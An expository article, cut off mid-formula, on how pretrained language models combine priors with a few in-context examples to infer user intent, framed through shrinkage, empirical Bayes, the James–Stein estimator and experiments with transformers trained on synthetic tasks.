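# The Priors That Pretrained Language Models Bring to Inferring User Intent from a Few Examples

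## Shrinkage, empirical Bayes and guessing what a user wants

A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous body of text to predict which words come next. Developers call this first and largest stage of training pretraining. People then use the model, often as a chatbot or assistant, by writing it a prompt. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same while it answers, so most of what it can learn about a particular person has to come from the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning. A few examples, choices or remarks seldom settle what somebody wants, so the model also relies on expectations from its training. How heavily it should rely on them is an old statistical problem. Statisticians worked out the theory mostly between the 1950s and the 1970s, under the names shrinkage and empirical Bayes.

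Suppose a traveller asks such an assistant for help with bookings. The assistant shows two flights, and the traveller picks the one that costs more and takes longer, then does the same some weeks later on another route. Most people prefer cheap, quick flights, so a single odd choice may be a slip, or may have a reason that won't come up again, such as a friend on the same plane. Two odd choices are harder to explain that way. Perhaps the traveller collects miles with one airline and accepts slower, more expensive flights to get them. The goal, preference or rule behind a person's choices is the user intent. The assistant never sees it directly, so it has to use the two bookings to decide what to offer the third time. Experimenters have set language models a task much like this one.

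### Prior, likelihood, posterior

Bayes' rule says how to combine the two bookings with what the assistant expected beforehand. The prior is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible answers before it sees the evidence. The likelihood of an answer is the probability of the evidence if that answer is true. The posterior is the set of probabilities after the evidence has come in. For two rival answers, $H_1$ and $H_2$, and observations $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the rule is easiest to read in logarithms:

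$$\log\frac{P(H_1\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(H_2\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}=\log\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x_i\mid H_1)}{P(x_i\mid H_2)}$$

The log posterior odds equal the log prior odds plus the sum of the log likelihood ratios. Suppose one traveller in ten is loyal enough to an airline to accept higher fares and longer trips. Also suppose that loyal travellers choose the slower, more expensive flight 70% of the time when their airline runs it, and that everyone else does so 10% of the time. The prior odds of loyalty are 1 to 9, or −2.20 in natural logs. Each choice of the slower, more expensive flight has a likelihood ratio of 7 and adds 1.95 to the log odds. The probability of loyalty is 44% after one such choice and 84% after two.

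Two separate changes to these numbers give nearly the same result. If only one traveller in a hundred is loyal, the two choices bring the probability of loyalty to 33%. If loyalty is as common as before but ordinary travellers pick the worse-looking flight 35% of the time, each choice has a likelihood ratio of only 2, and the probability ends at 31%. An observer who hears only "about a third" cannot tell whether the assistant thinks loyalty is rare or choices are unreliable evidence of it.

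The sum also assumes that the choices are independent once the intent is fixed. If the second booking was the return leg of the first, it adds very little evidence about the intent, and an assistant that adds the full 1.95 counts the same evidence twice.

### The normal model

Preferences vary in strength, which a yes-or-no hypothesis captures only crudely. Let θ measure how strongly a traveller prefers cheap, quick flights. It is positive if they prefer them, zero if they don't care, and negative if they reliably go the other way. Across travellers, θ follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean $m$ and variance $t^2$, which measures how much travellers differ from one another. Each of $n$ choices gives a reading of θ with independent normal noise of variance $s^2$. A real choice between two flights carries less information than a numerical reading, but the estimate is pulled toward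 the prior in the same way.

Up to a constant, the log of the posterior is then

$$-\frac{(\theta-m)^2}{2t^2}-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(x_i-\theta)^2}{2s^2},$$

with the log prior on the left and the log likelihood on the right. This is a quadratic in θ, so the posterior is again normal, and its peak is also its mean. At the peak the slope is zero, which means $(\theta-m)/t^2=n(\bar x-\theta)/s^2$, where $\bar x$ is the average of this traveller's own readings. Solving for θ gives the best estimate under squared error:

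$$\hat\theta=B\,m+(1-B)\,\bar x,\qquad B=\frac{s^2}{s^2+n\,t^2}.$$

$B$ is the shrinkage weight, the share of the estimate that comes from the prior mean. It runs from 0 (data only) to 1 (prior only). Noisy evidence pushes it up; a diverse population or a longer record pushes it down. The posterior variance is $Bt^2$. (Some textbooks use the letter $B$ for the weight on the data instead, so formulas from elsewhere may look upside down.)

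Suppose the population mean is $m=0.8$, so travellers on average clearly like cheap, quick flights, and the noise is $s^2=1$. One traveller's four choices average −0.6. If the true spread is $t^2=0.25$, then $B=1/(1+4\times0.25)=0.5$ and the estimate is $0.4-0.3=0.1$. The posterior standard deviation is 0.35, so the sign of this traveller's preference is very uncertain. A model that uses $t^2=0.05$ puts five sixths of the weight on the prior mean and gets 0.57. Its posterior is also narrow, so it assigns a probability above 99% that the traveller likes cheap, quick flights, even though the four choices average below zero. A model that uses $t^2=1$ has $B=0.2$ and gets −0.32.

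All three estimates come from the same four choices, but those choices alone can't show which estimate is right, because that depends on how much travellers differ. Over-shrinkage means giving the prior more weight than the true spread of users and the noise in the evidence justify, and under-shrinkage means giving it less. If the true $t^2$ is 0.25, the estimate of 0.57 is over-shrunk and the estimate of −0.32 is under-shrunk. If the true $t^2$ were 0.05, 0.57 would be exactly right.

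The weight also affects how far a user can steer a model. A model's default is what it does when the prompt contains no information about the user or the perspective wanted. Here, it would presumably recommend the cheap flight. In-context steerability is how far a model changes its outputs to fit information in the prompt that departs from that default. A model that shrinks too much is hard to steer with a few examples, while one that shrinks too little can change its outputs too much because of a single stray choice.

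### Good on average, bad for unusual users

Correct shrinkage minimises the average squared error over the population. In the example, an assistant that ignored the prior and reported each traveller's own average would have an expected squared error of $s^2/n=0.25$. One that ignored the choices and estimated 0.8 for everyone would also have an expected squared error of 0.25, the variance of the population. Correct shrinkage halves the error to 0.125.

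For one particular traveller the sum comes out differently. Hold θ fixed and the expected squared error of the shrunken estimate is

$$B^2(\theta-m)^2+(1-B)^2\,\frac{s^2}{n}.$$

The first term is the squared bias toward the mean, and it grows with the distance between this traveller's taste and the mean. With $B=0.5$, shrinkage does worse than the traveller's own average once θ lies more than 0.87 from 0.8, which is true of about one traveller in twelve. A traveller whose true taste is −0.6 gets an expected error of 0.55, more than double that of the plain average. The assistant's reasoning is still sound, because after only four choices, most travellers with an average of −0.6 have tastes closer to the mean and happened to make unrepresentative choices. Shrinkage improves the estimates for most of them, at the expense of the rare traveller whose taste really is −0.6. More choices reduce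 this problem, since $B$ falls toward zero as $n$ grows.

So one user feeling misread is weak evidence that a model's prior is wrong. A tester needs results from many users, or at many values of $n$, to distinguish correct shrinkage from a fault.

### Learning the prior from other people

So far we have taken $m$ and $t^2$ as given. Empirical Bayes estimates the prior from data on many similar cases, then applies it to each case. Herbert Robbins named the idea in his 1956 paper *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics*. He supposed that the same estimation problem keeps recurring, with a known noise distribution and a fixed but unknown prior. He showed that observations from earlier cases can make up for not knowing the prior, even though the true values behind them usually remain unknown.

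His neatest example concerns counts, such as accidents per driver, that follow a Poisson distribution around each person's own rate. The best estimate of the rate for someone with a count of $x$ is approximately

$$(x+1)\times\frac{\text{number of earlier cases with count }x+1}{\text{number of earlier cases with count }x}.$$

If 200 earlier drivers had two accidents and 50 had three, the estimate for a new driver with two is $3\times50/200=0.75$. The formula doesn't use the prior, yet it converges on the ideal Bayes estimate for any prior as the number of recorded drivers grows. Zhang (2003), in *Compound Decision Theory and Empirical Bayes Methods*, recalls that the statistician Jerzy Neyman called this and a related theory by Robbins "two breakthroughs".

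Charles Stein reached similar ground from the opposite side, with no prior at all. Take $p$ unrelated quantities with true values $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_p$ and one reading $X_i$ of each, with noise variance 1. The obvious estimate of each θ is its own reading, and the expected total squared error is then $p$. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, proved that some other rule does better whatever the true values are, provided there are at least three of them. James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, supplied a simple one in 1961:

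$$\hat\theta^{JS}=\left(1-\frac{p-2}{\|X\|^2}\right)X,\qquad \|X\|^2=\sum_i X_i^2.$$

Part of the intuition is geometric. Noise makes the vector of readings too long, so that on average $\|X\|^2$ exceeds $\|\theta\|^2$ by $p$. Pulling every reading toward zero corrects part of the excess.

The proof also shows where the number three comes from. Subtract $c\,X/\|X\|^2$ from the readings, for some constant $c$, and expand the squared error. The only awkward term is the average product of the noise $X-\theta$ with the correction $X/\|X\|^2$. Integration by parts turns that product into the average of the correction's own derivatives, summed over the $p$ coordinates. They add up to $(p-2)/\|X\|^2$, with $p$ from the numerators and −2 from the denominator that they share. The expected error is therefore

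$$p-\bigl[2c(p-2)-c^2\bigr]\,E\!\left[\frac{1}{\|X\|^2}\right],$$

which is smallest at $c=p-2$, where the saving is $(p-2)^2E[1/\|X\|^2]$. For $p\ge3$ the saving is positive at every θ. The total error is 2 when all the true values are zero and climbs toward $p$ as they move away. With one or two quantities no rule beats the plain readings everywhere.

Bradley Efron and Carl Morris joined the two lines of work in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (1975), where they assumed that the true values come from a normal population with mean zero and variance $A$. The ideal shrinkage weight $B$ is then $1/(1+A)$, and $(p-2)/\|X\|^2$ is an unbiased estimate of it. James and Stein's rule is thus the normal model with $B$ estimated from the scatter of the data. Readings that lie far apart imply a diverse population, so the rule shrinks them little. Not knowing $A$ adds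 little error. For ten cases with $A=1$, the error is 20% above the ideal Bayes error, according to Efron's textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*.

Their best-known test used the batting averages of 18 baseball players after 45 turns at bat in 1970, treating their averages over the rest of the season as the truth. The value of $B$ estimated from the data was 0.79. Shrinking toward the group mean cut the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 on their transformed scale and moved the estimate closer to the truth for 15 of the 18 players. Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris had included because he was unusually good, had hit .400. Shrinkage lowered his estimate to .290, but he hit .346 over the rest of the season.

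A second data set has unequal sample sizes, just as an assistant has more examples from some users than from others. It gives rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities of El Salvador. A figure is often extreme only because its sample is small. The city with the highest measured excess, 0.293, had a very noisy figure, so $B$ was 0.88 and the estimate fell to 0.035. The second-highest figure, 0.214, was far more precise, and its estimate fell only to 0.192.

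Efron and Morris knew that shrinkage can hurt unusual cases like Clemente. It is guaranteed to lower the total expected error, but it can raise the expected error for a single case to about $p/4$ times that of its own reading. Efron's chapter gives a simulation with nine true values between −0.81 and 1.89 and a tenth at 4. Shrinkage lowered the total error from 10.12 to 8.13 but nearly doubled the error for the tenth. He calls this danger "the tyranny of the majority". One remedy is to cap how far the estimate may move from a person's own data. In the baseball example, a cap of one standard deviation raises Clemente's estimate from .294 (on Efron's slightly different calculation) to .334 and loses only about 10% of the overall gain.

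Much the same method applies to real users. Dedieu, Mazumder and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Modeling and Shrinkage for User Session Length Prediction in Media Streaming*, predicted how long people would listen to a music service. They pooled all users' sessions to estimate how much session length varies between users and how much it varies for the same user. This works when there are many users, even if each has only a handful of sessions. Their methods had 13% to 19% lower mean absolute error than a baseline on two data sets.

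### Is pretraining empirical Bayes?

A pretrained language model facing a new user is in roughly the same position as Robbins's statistician facing the newest case. It has processed text by a vast number of people, and predicting that text well requires some knowledge of what people tend to want and how much they differ. When a new person supplies a few choices, the model combines them with what it learned in training, which is why many theorists treat in-context learning as Bayesian prediction. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls the inference "amortized" because the model does the heavy computation of learning the rule once, in training, and then reuses the rule with every prompt. During training, the model also inherits the assumptions of its training mixture.

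Cannella, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Universal priors*, studied a case where the likeness is exact. They generated many artificial populations at random, drew Poisson counts from each, and trained a transformer (the network design behind most language models) to estimate the rates behind the counts. They proved that an ideal estimator trained on this mixture comes close to the best possible error for any population within a fixed range, including populations unlike those it trained on. They also checked numerically that the transformer approximates this ideal estimator. The approach works because the estimator can infer from a large batch of counts which population the batch came from.

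A prompt with one traveller's four bookings contains no such batch, so it gives some evidence about this person but almost none about how people in general differ. Whatever the model uses for $m$ and $t^2$ must already be in its weights, and the prompt can do little to correct it.

This matters because web text is not a sample of the model's users. Common Crawl, the web archive from which Google, Meta, Hugging Face and others have built pretraining data sets, notes an "overrepresentation of English-language content". People who write about flights on the web are also an unusual subset of the people who book them, and somebody who got what they wanted has little reason to post. Robbins's method needs a fixed prior, but the population of users keeps changing. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reported 700 million weekly users in 2025, with especially rapid growth in low- and middle-income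 countries. Among users whose first names suggest a gender, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025.

Efron asks "Which others?" of every method that learns from the experience of others. For a language model, those others shape its prior, and survey evidence suggests that this prior has the wrong mean and too little spread. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reviews this evidence and reports that models' answers are closer to Western values than to others and less diverse than real people's. The lack of diversity is worst in models further trained to follow instructions. These findings concern opinions on survey questions, and a model could still have a decent prior over tastes in flights, but they make a wrong mean and a narrow spread the natural things to look for.

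The shape of the prior matters too. A normal distribution has thin tails, so it treats very unusual people as almost impossible. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, compared thin-tailed and heavy-tailed mixtures of training tasks. Heavier tails made it easier to identify the right task from the prompt when the new task was unlike the usual ones, but they made learning from limited training data worse. The experiments used numerical tasks such as random processes, so applying the results to users' tastes is an extrapolation. Still, they suggest that heavier-tailed training data could help a model infer what unusual users want, with the same tradeoff.

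### Five faults that look alike

Even an ideal predictor gets users wrong, so a fair test of a model has to subtract that unavoidable error. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) uses a standard identity to split expected squared error into a posterior variance, which no model can avoid and which shrinks as the context grows, and a Bayes gap, which measures how far the model is from the ideal predictor. With four choices in the running example, the posterior variance is 0.125. The model with $t^2=0.05$ has an average error of 0.181, so its Bayes gap is 0.056. The model with $t^2=1$ has an average error of 0.170 and a gap of 0.045. Both gaps are small compared with the posterior variance, so a test with few users will easily miss them.

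If a model leans too far toward its default, the cause may be its prior mean, the spread of its prior, its estimate of how noisy the evidence is, the way it updates, or the way it turns beliefs into actions. The table shows how each problem would affect the model's handling of the traveller above if the number of choices grew while their average stayed at −0.6.

| Estimate of θ after n choices | n = 0 | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
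|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoner | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.10 | −0.32 | −0.52 |
| Wrong prior mean (1.6 instead of 0.8) | 1.60 | 1.16 | 0.50 | −0.16 | −0.47 |
| Wrong spread (0.05 instead of 0.25) | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.18 | −0.27 |
| Wrong noise level (5 instead of 1) | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.18 | −0.27 |
| Non-updating after the first choice | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Correct belief, no action on it | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.10 | −0.32 | −0.52 |

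At four choices, four of the five faults give values between 0.50 and 0.57. Many tests in effect use a single small $n$, so they can't distinguish these four faults.

The error from a wrong prior mean is largest at $n=0$, shrinks in proportion to $B$, and has the same direction for every user. A spread that is too narrow doesn't affect the estimate at $n=0$, but the error it causes then grows, peaks at about nine choices with these numbers, and fades slowly. The direction of this error differs between users because everyone's estimate is pulled toward the middle, so the assistant underestimates how much the keenest bargain hunters care about price and overestimates it for people like this traveller. Tomkins, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Rapidly Personalizing Mobile Health Treatment Policies with Limited Data*, found a related asymmetry when they built a system that sends people prompts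 to exercise. The prior mean influenced their algorithm less as data came in, while the assumed variance between users kept determining how much it pooled each user's data with everyone else's. They therefore re-estimated that variance throughout the trial.

The wrong-spread and wrong-noise rows agree at every $n$ because the estimate depends on the two variances only through their ratio, $s^2/t^2$, as it does in Dedieu and colleagues' formula. More choices of the same kind will therefore never separate the two errors. A tester could instead compare the model's confidence, since the posterior variance after four choices is 0.04 with the narrow spread and 0.21 with the exaggerated noise. Another test is to have the traveller state a preference outright. A model that assumes too narrow a spread of preferences across the population should still adjust too little, but an error about the noise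 in choices need not affect how the model treats statements.

A non-updating model keeps failing to use new evidence, however much accumulates. The one in the table updates correctly on the first choice and then stops updating. Long runs distinguish it from models that over-shrink. By 64 choices, $B$ has crossed zero even for the badly over-shrinking models (at the 27th choice, against the sixth for a correct reasoner), but it stays at 0.52 for the non-updating one. A flat line can be rational, however. If a reasoner suspects that all the choices share a hidden distortion, such as an employer who does the booking, further choices can't average the distortion away, and $B$ levels off above zero. A tester therefore has to supply evidence that is independent, and visibly so, before calling a plateau a failure.

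A model may also estimate the traveller's preference correctly but not act on the estimate. When asked what the traveller prefers, it may give the figures in the first row of the table and still recommend the cheap flight. Stated estimates alone can't reveal this, so the tester has to collect both estimates and recommendations at each $n$. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad for the traveller, the recommendation should switch at the sixth choice, where the correct estimate drops below zero. If a needlessly expensive ticket is the worse mistake, the assistant should switch later, once its estimate is far enough below zero to justify the risk.

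## Transformers trained on data with a known prior

Nobody can write down the prior that a language model learned from web text, so when the model's guess about a user looks odd, nobody can compute the right guess. Some researchers avoid this problem by generating the training data themselves. They choose a prior, write a program that samples tasks from it, train a small transformer on those tasks, and compare its answers with the exact Bayesian ones.

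### Why prediction training gives Bayesian answers

Suppose an experimenter has two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 20% of the time. For each training sequence, she picks a coin at random and records a run of flips. The network sees only the flips and predicts the probability that each next flip is heads. Of the sequences that begin with two heads, 86.7% continue with a third, so 86.7% is the best prediction, and training pushes the network toward it. Bayes' rule, which nobody programmed into the network, gives the same number. After two heads, the posterior probability that this is the 90% coin is 95.3%, and averaging the two coins' rates with their posterior probabilities as weights gives 86.7%.

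The general argument is short. Language models train on log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to whatever came next. If $p$ is the true distribution of the next item after a context $c$, and $q$ is the model's prediction, the expected loss is

$$E[-\log q(x\mid c)]=H\bigl(p(\cdot\mid c)\bigr)+\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid c)\bigr).$$

The entropy $H$ is the unpredictability that remains whatever the model does. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far $q$ is from $p$ and is zero only when they are equal. The lowest loss therefore requires $q=p$ after every context that occurs in training. If each sequence comes from a hidden task θ, drawn from a prior, then

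$$p(x_{n+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)=\int p(x_{n+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_n,\theta)\;p(\theta\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\,d\theta.$$

Statisticians call this the posterior predictive distribution. It averages the predictions of all the tasks, weighting each task by its posterior probability. With squared error instead of log loss, the best output is the posterior mean. In both cases, the prior is the frequency of each task in the training data.

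This describes the minimum of the loss, which real training may not reach. The loss also weights the divergence in each context by how often that context occurs. If only one training sequence in a million resembles what a particular user writes, even a large error on that user barely changes the loss, so training does little to correct it.

### Hidden concepts in text

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) applied this reasoning to language models in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, and much later work builds on theirs. They assumed that every document has a hidden "concept", such as the usual format of a short biography, which governs what text tends to come next. A model has to infer this concept from the document's opening to predict the rest well. It uses the same ability when a prompt contains examples. Given two names with their nationalities, followed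 by the name Marie Curie, OpenAI's GPT-3 gave "Polish" the highest probability.

The difficulty is that biographies don't jump from one person's nationality to another person's name, so such a prompt is very improbable as a document. Xie and colleagues modelled each concept as a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unobserved states and emits a word from each. They compared the likelihood of a prompt with $n$ examples under a wrong concept θ and under the right one, θ*:

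$$\frac{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta)}{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta^*)}=\exp\bigl(n\,r_n(\theta)\bigr),$$

where $r_n$ is the average log likelihood ratio per example. Each example adds evidence for θ*, while each unnatural join between examples can add a limited amount of misleading evidence. If the examples outweigh the joins for every wrong concept, $r_n$ settles below zero and the ratio shrinks exponentially. The model's most likely answer then becomes the best one available. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence per join.

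The proof assumes that the model has learned the pretraining distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept was among those in pretraining. Xie and colleagues tested their ideas on GINC, an artificial data set of 1,000 documents and about 10 million words from five concepts. Transformers and LSTMs (an older type of network) both became more accurate with more examples and with longer ones. When all the training documents came from a single concept, extra examples brought no improvement. In-context learning also did not appear after training on random text that contained every possible transition between words. A transformer trained on the five concepts failed on prompts from five new ones. Bayes' rule predicts this failure, because no amount of evidence can raise a prior probability of zero.

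Other results fit the theory less well. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10% to 40%. This may still be consistent with Bayes' rule, because under the pretraining distribution the examples in a prompt aren't independent and their order can be informative. Pretraining loss also predicted in-context learning poorly. In one setting, a 12-layer transformer with a loss of 1.33 on held-out text answered 81% of prompts correctly, while an LSTM with a slightly worse loss of 1.35 answered 96% correctly.

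### The spread of tasks sets the penalty

For numerical tasks the exact Bayesian answer has a simple formula. In linear regression, each example consists of some features $x$ and an outcome $y=w\cdot x+\text{noise}$, and the hidden weights $w$ are the task. For two flights, the features could be the differences in price, duration and number of stops, and $w$ would be how much this traveller cares about each. Suppose the experimenter draws every weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. Up to a constant, the log posterior is

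$$-\frac{\|y-Xw\|^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac{\|w\|^2}{2\tau^2},$$

where $X$ holds the features of all the examples and $y$ their outcomes. Multiplying by $-2\sigma^2$ turns the search for the peak into a search for the $w$ that minimises

$$\|y-Xw\|^2+\lambda\|w\|^2,\qquad \lambda=\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2},$$

and the solution is $\hat w=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y$. This is ridge regression, a standard method that fits the data while penalising large weights. An analyst normally has to choose the penalty λ. Here the training tasks determine it: halve their variance and the penalty doubles. With a single feature that always equals 1, the solution reduces to the normal shrinkage formula with a prior mean of zero.

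If the prior has mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, the answer, as *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) derives it, is

$$\hat w=\left(\frac{X^\top X}{\sigma^2}+\Sigma_0^{-1}\right)^{-1}\left(\frac{X^\top y}{\sigma^2}+\Sigma_0^{-1}\mu_0\right).$$

Shrinkage now differs from one taste to another. If the two flights on offer always have the same number of stops, the traveller's choices contain no direct information about their taste for stops. The estimate of that taste stays at its prior mean however many choices they make, unless the prior links it to a taste that the choices do reveal. A model can therefore learn a user's attitude to price quickly while still relying entirely on its prior for their attitude to stops.

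Trained transformers find this solution, at least in small problems. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) used tasks with eight features and varied the noise and the spread of the tasks. The comparison focused on prompts with fewer than eight examples, where many different weights fit the data perfectly and the prior determines which to choose. At every ratio of noise to spread, the network's predictions were closest to ridge regression with the Bayes-optimal penalty. So the network had learned from its training data how strongly to shrink the weights and what values to shrink them toward.

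*Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) proved that a transformer's weights can be set to carry out ridge regression to any desired precision. The proof doesn't show that training finds such weights, so the match in trained networks is important. According to the review *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), later work extended full Bayesian inference in context to generalized linear models, which include models of yes-or-no choices.

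### Empirical Bayes in one pass

In the regression experiments, every task comes from the same population, so the network can store the population's mean and spread in its weights. *Solving Empirical Bayes via Transformers* (Teh, Jabbour and Polyanskiy, 2025) studies a harder problem, in which the population changes from prompt to prompt. In this problem, due to Robbins, the network receives $n$ Poisson counts $X_1,\dots,X_n$ and has to estimate the rate $\theta_i$ behind each one without knowing the distribution $\pi$ of the rates. The paper measures success by regret, the network's mean squared error minus that of an ideal estimator that knows $\pi$.

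Robbins's formula is erratic in practice because it is a ratio of observed frequencies, which a few cases can change a lot. It can even assign a lower rate to a person with a higher count. The strongest classical alternative, nonparametric maximum likelihood (NPMLE), is accurate but slow. It searches distributions of any shape for the one that makes the observed counts most probable, then uses it as the prior in Bayes' rule.

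Teh and colleagues trained only on synthetic data. Each training prompt had 512 counts, and the network learned to estimate the true rates behind them by minimising squared error. The rates lay between 0 and 50 and came from two generators of artificial populations. The first passed random numbers through small random neural networks and mixed four of the resulting distributions. The second, a Dirichlet process, often repeated earlier rates, producing clusters of people with the same rate. The trained networks had no information about position because the order of the counts is irrelevant. They were tiny, with fewer than 100,000 parameters each, and the two selected for testing, with 18 and 24 layers, had about 25,600 each.

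Why can a transformer do this at all? In its attention layers, each item in the input takes a weighted average over the others, with weights that add up to one. Suppose an item with count $x$ gives a weight proportional to 1 to every item with count $x$, and a weight proportional to $x+1$ to every item with count $x+1$. If $N(x)$ is the number of items with count $x$, the share of attention that stays on count $x$ is

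$$z=\frac{N(x)}{N(x)+(x+1)N(x+1)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac1z-1=(x+1)\frac{N(x+1)}{N(x)},$$

which is Robbins's formula. With 200 drivers who had two accidents and 50 who had three, $z$ is 0.571 and the estimate is 0.75, as before. Teh and colleagues proved that a transformer can approximate this rule, with a cap on its output, and NPMLE as well.

They then tested the frozen networks on real data. For hockey players, they predicted each season's goals from the previous season's, using seasons from 1989 to 2019. For baseball players, they predicted the rest of a season from its first fifth (batters) or sixth (pitchers). For almost 18,000 books, they predicted how often each word would appear in the rest of the book from roughly the first 2,000 words. The table shows how much each method reduced the root-mean-square error, compared with taking each count at face value.

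| Reduction in error (%) | Robbins | NPMLE | Transformer, 18 layers | Transformer, 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hockey, all players | −30.6 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Hockey, defenders | −19.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Hockey, centers | −49.9 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Hockey, wingers | −42.6 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Baseball, batting | −32.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Baseball, pitching | −21.7 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
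| Books | −4.6 | 10.8 | 10.4 | 11.4 |

All the gains look small partly because the target is itself a noisy count, which even someone who knew a player's true rate couldn't predict exactly. The transformers' lead over NPMLE is smaller still. It was statistically significant for defenders, centers and both baseball groups, but not for wingers or for all hockey players together. On books, the 18-layer network was clearly worse than NPMLE, and the 24-layer network's lead was not significant. On synthetic data, NPMLE also matched or beat the transformers in some tests with long inputs. Overall, networks trained entirely on synthetic populations roughly matched NPMLE, the best classical method, on real ones, often beat it slightly, and ran almost 100 times faster.

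To find out how the networks work, Teh and colleagues used linear probes, small decoders that estimate a chosen quantity from each layer's internal activity. They probed for the frequency of each count, which Robbins's formula uses, and for the probability of each count under NPMLE's estimated population. Both became harder to decode in deeper layers, while the count itself stayed easy to decode throughout. Teh and colleagues concluded that the networks use neither classical method. This evidence is fairly weak, because early layers could compute the frequencies and later layers could discard them after use.

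### Adapting to a population outside the training set

The theorem by Cannella and colleagues about unfamiliar populations needs only a very simple generator, which picks $k$ rates at random between 0 and a maximum $A$ and gives them random proportions. They used $k=10$ for 512 counts. A real population may have a smooth range of rates, but Poisson noise blurs the difference, so ten well-chosen rates can produce almost the same counts.

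The proof requires the prior over populations to be "thick", meaning that it gives enough probability to populations whose counts look nearly like those of any possible population. As the prompt supplies more counts, the posterior over populations concentrates near the true one, and the estimate for each person equals the Bayes estimate under a prior inferred from the other $n-1$ people. The regret of the ideal estimator is at most a constant times

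$$\frac{\log^3 n}{n(\log\log n)^2},$$

whatever the population between 0 and $A$. That is only a factor of $\log n$ above the best guarantee that any method can give.

The theorem assumes that the transformer has learned the ideal estimator, and the amount of training data the proof requires grows faster than any power of $n$. Cannella and colleagues checked the assumption in cases where they could compute the ideal answer, with only 2, 5 or 10 populations in training. They chose populations on which the ideal estimator makes sizeable errors, because otherwise two good estimators would agree just by being close to the truth. The transformer's answers differed from the ideal ones by far less than those errors, so it reproduced even the mistakes that its prior implies.

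They also found that a network trained on 512 counts underuses the evidence when it receives 2,048. It behaves as if it had raised the likelihood to the power 512/2,048, or one quarter, giving the longer prompt only the weight of 512 counts. This happens because, without information about position, the network's output depends only on the proportions of the different counts, so repeating the whole prompt four times changes nothing. Its regret stops improving when the prompt is much longer than those in training. A tester who saw only this plateau might attribute it to a strong prior. Language models have information about position, so they need not share this exact fault, but the length of the training examples is another possible cause of weak updating.

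Such guarantees may also hold only on average. In *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on simulated data to estimate quantities such as the average effect of a treatment, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. They proved that the estimates are as precise as possible for all but a vanishing share of populations, if the populations come from a distribution reasonably close to the training one. For the guarantee to cover one fixed population, the number of training samples may have to be exponential in the complexity of the prior. As with unusual users, the average error can be low even when errors on rare cases are large.

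### Keeping the training tasks or going beyond them

What happens if the training data contain only a limited number of different tasks? Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, drew $M$ regression tasks from a normal distribution and reused them throughout training. The predictor with the lowest training loss then has a prior that contains those $M$ tasks and nothing else:

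$$\hat w=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\pi_i\,w^{(i)},\qquad \pi_i\propto\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\bigl(y_j-w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\bigr)^2\right).$$

The best predictor averages the training tasks, giving more weight to those that fit the examples. As the number of tasks grows without limit, it approaches ridge regression, as *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024) also notes.

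Discrete and normal priors lead to very different estimates for a user who resembles nobody in training. Suppose training contained three equally common kinds of traveller, whose preferences for cheap, quick flights were 1.3, 0.8 and 0.3, and the noise variance is 1. A new traveller's choices average −0.6. The discrete predictor estimates 0.35 after four choices and 0.30 after sixteen, then stays at 0.30 with growing confidence. With a normal prior of the same mean, the estimate would eventually approach −0.6. The discrete predictor is still updating correctly given its prior, but an observer could mistake it for a model that doesn't update.

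With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the discrete predictor and did badly on new tasks. As $M$ increased, they approached ridge regression much faster than the discrete predictor did. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks for problems with eight features. More training on the same tasks moved the network toward the discrete predictor below this threshold and toward ridge regression above it, even though the discrete predictor would have had a lower training loss. The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of features doubled, even though the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. Raventós and colleagues called the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian because the network no longer used the training distribution as its prior.

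Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, disagreed with that label and with part of the finding. They studied regression, classification, and a task in which the network sees balls from an urn and predicts the next one. In each, they described the network as a mixture of a memorizing predictor $M$, whose prior contains only the training tasks, and a generalizing predictor $G$, whose prior is the distribution behind those tasks. After $N$ training steps on $D$ tasks, the log odds of the memorizing predictor are

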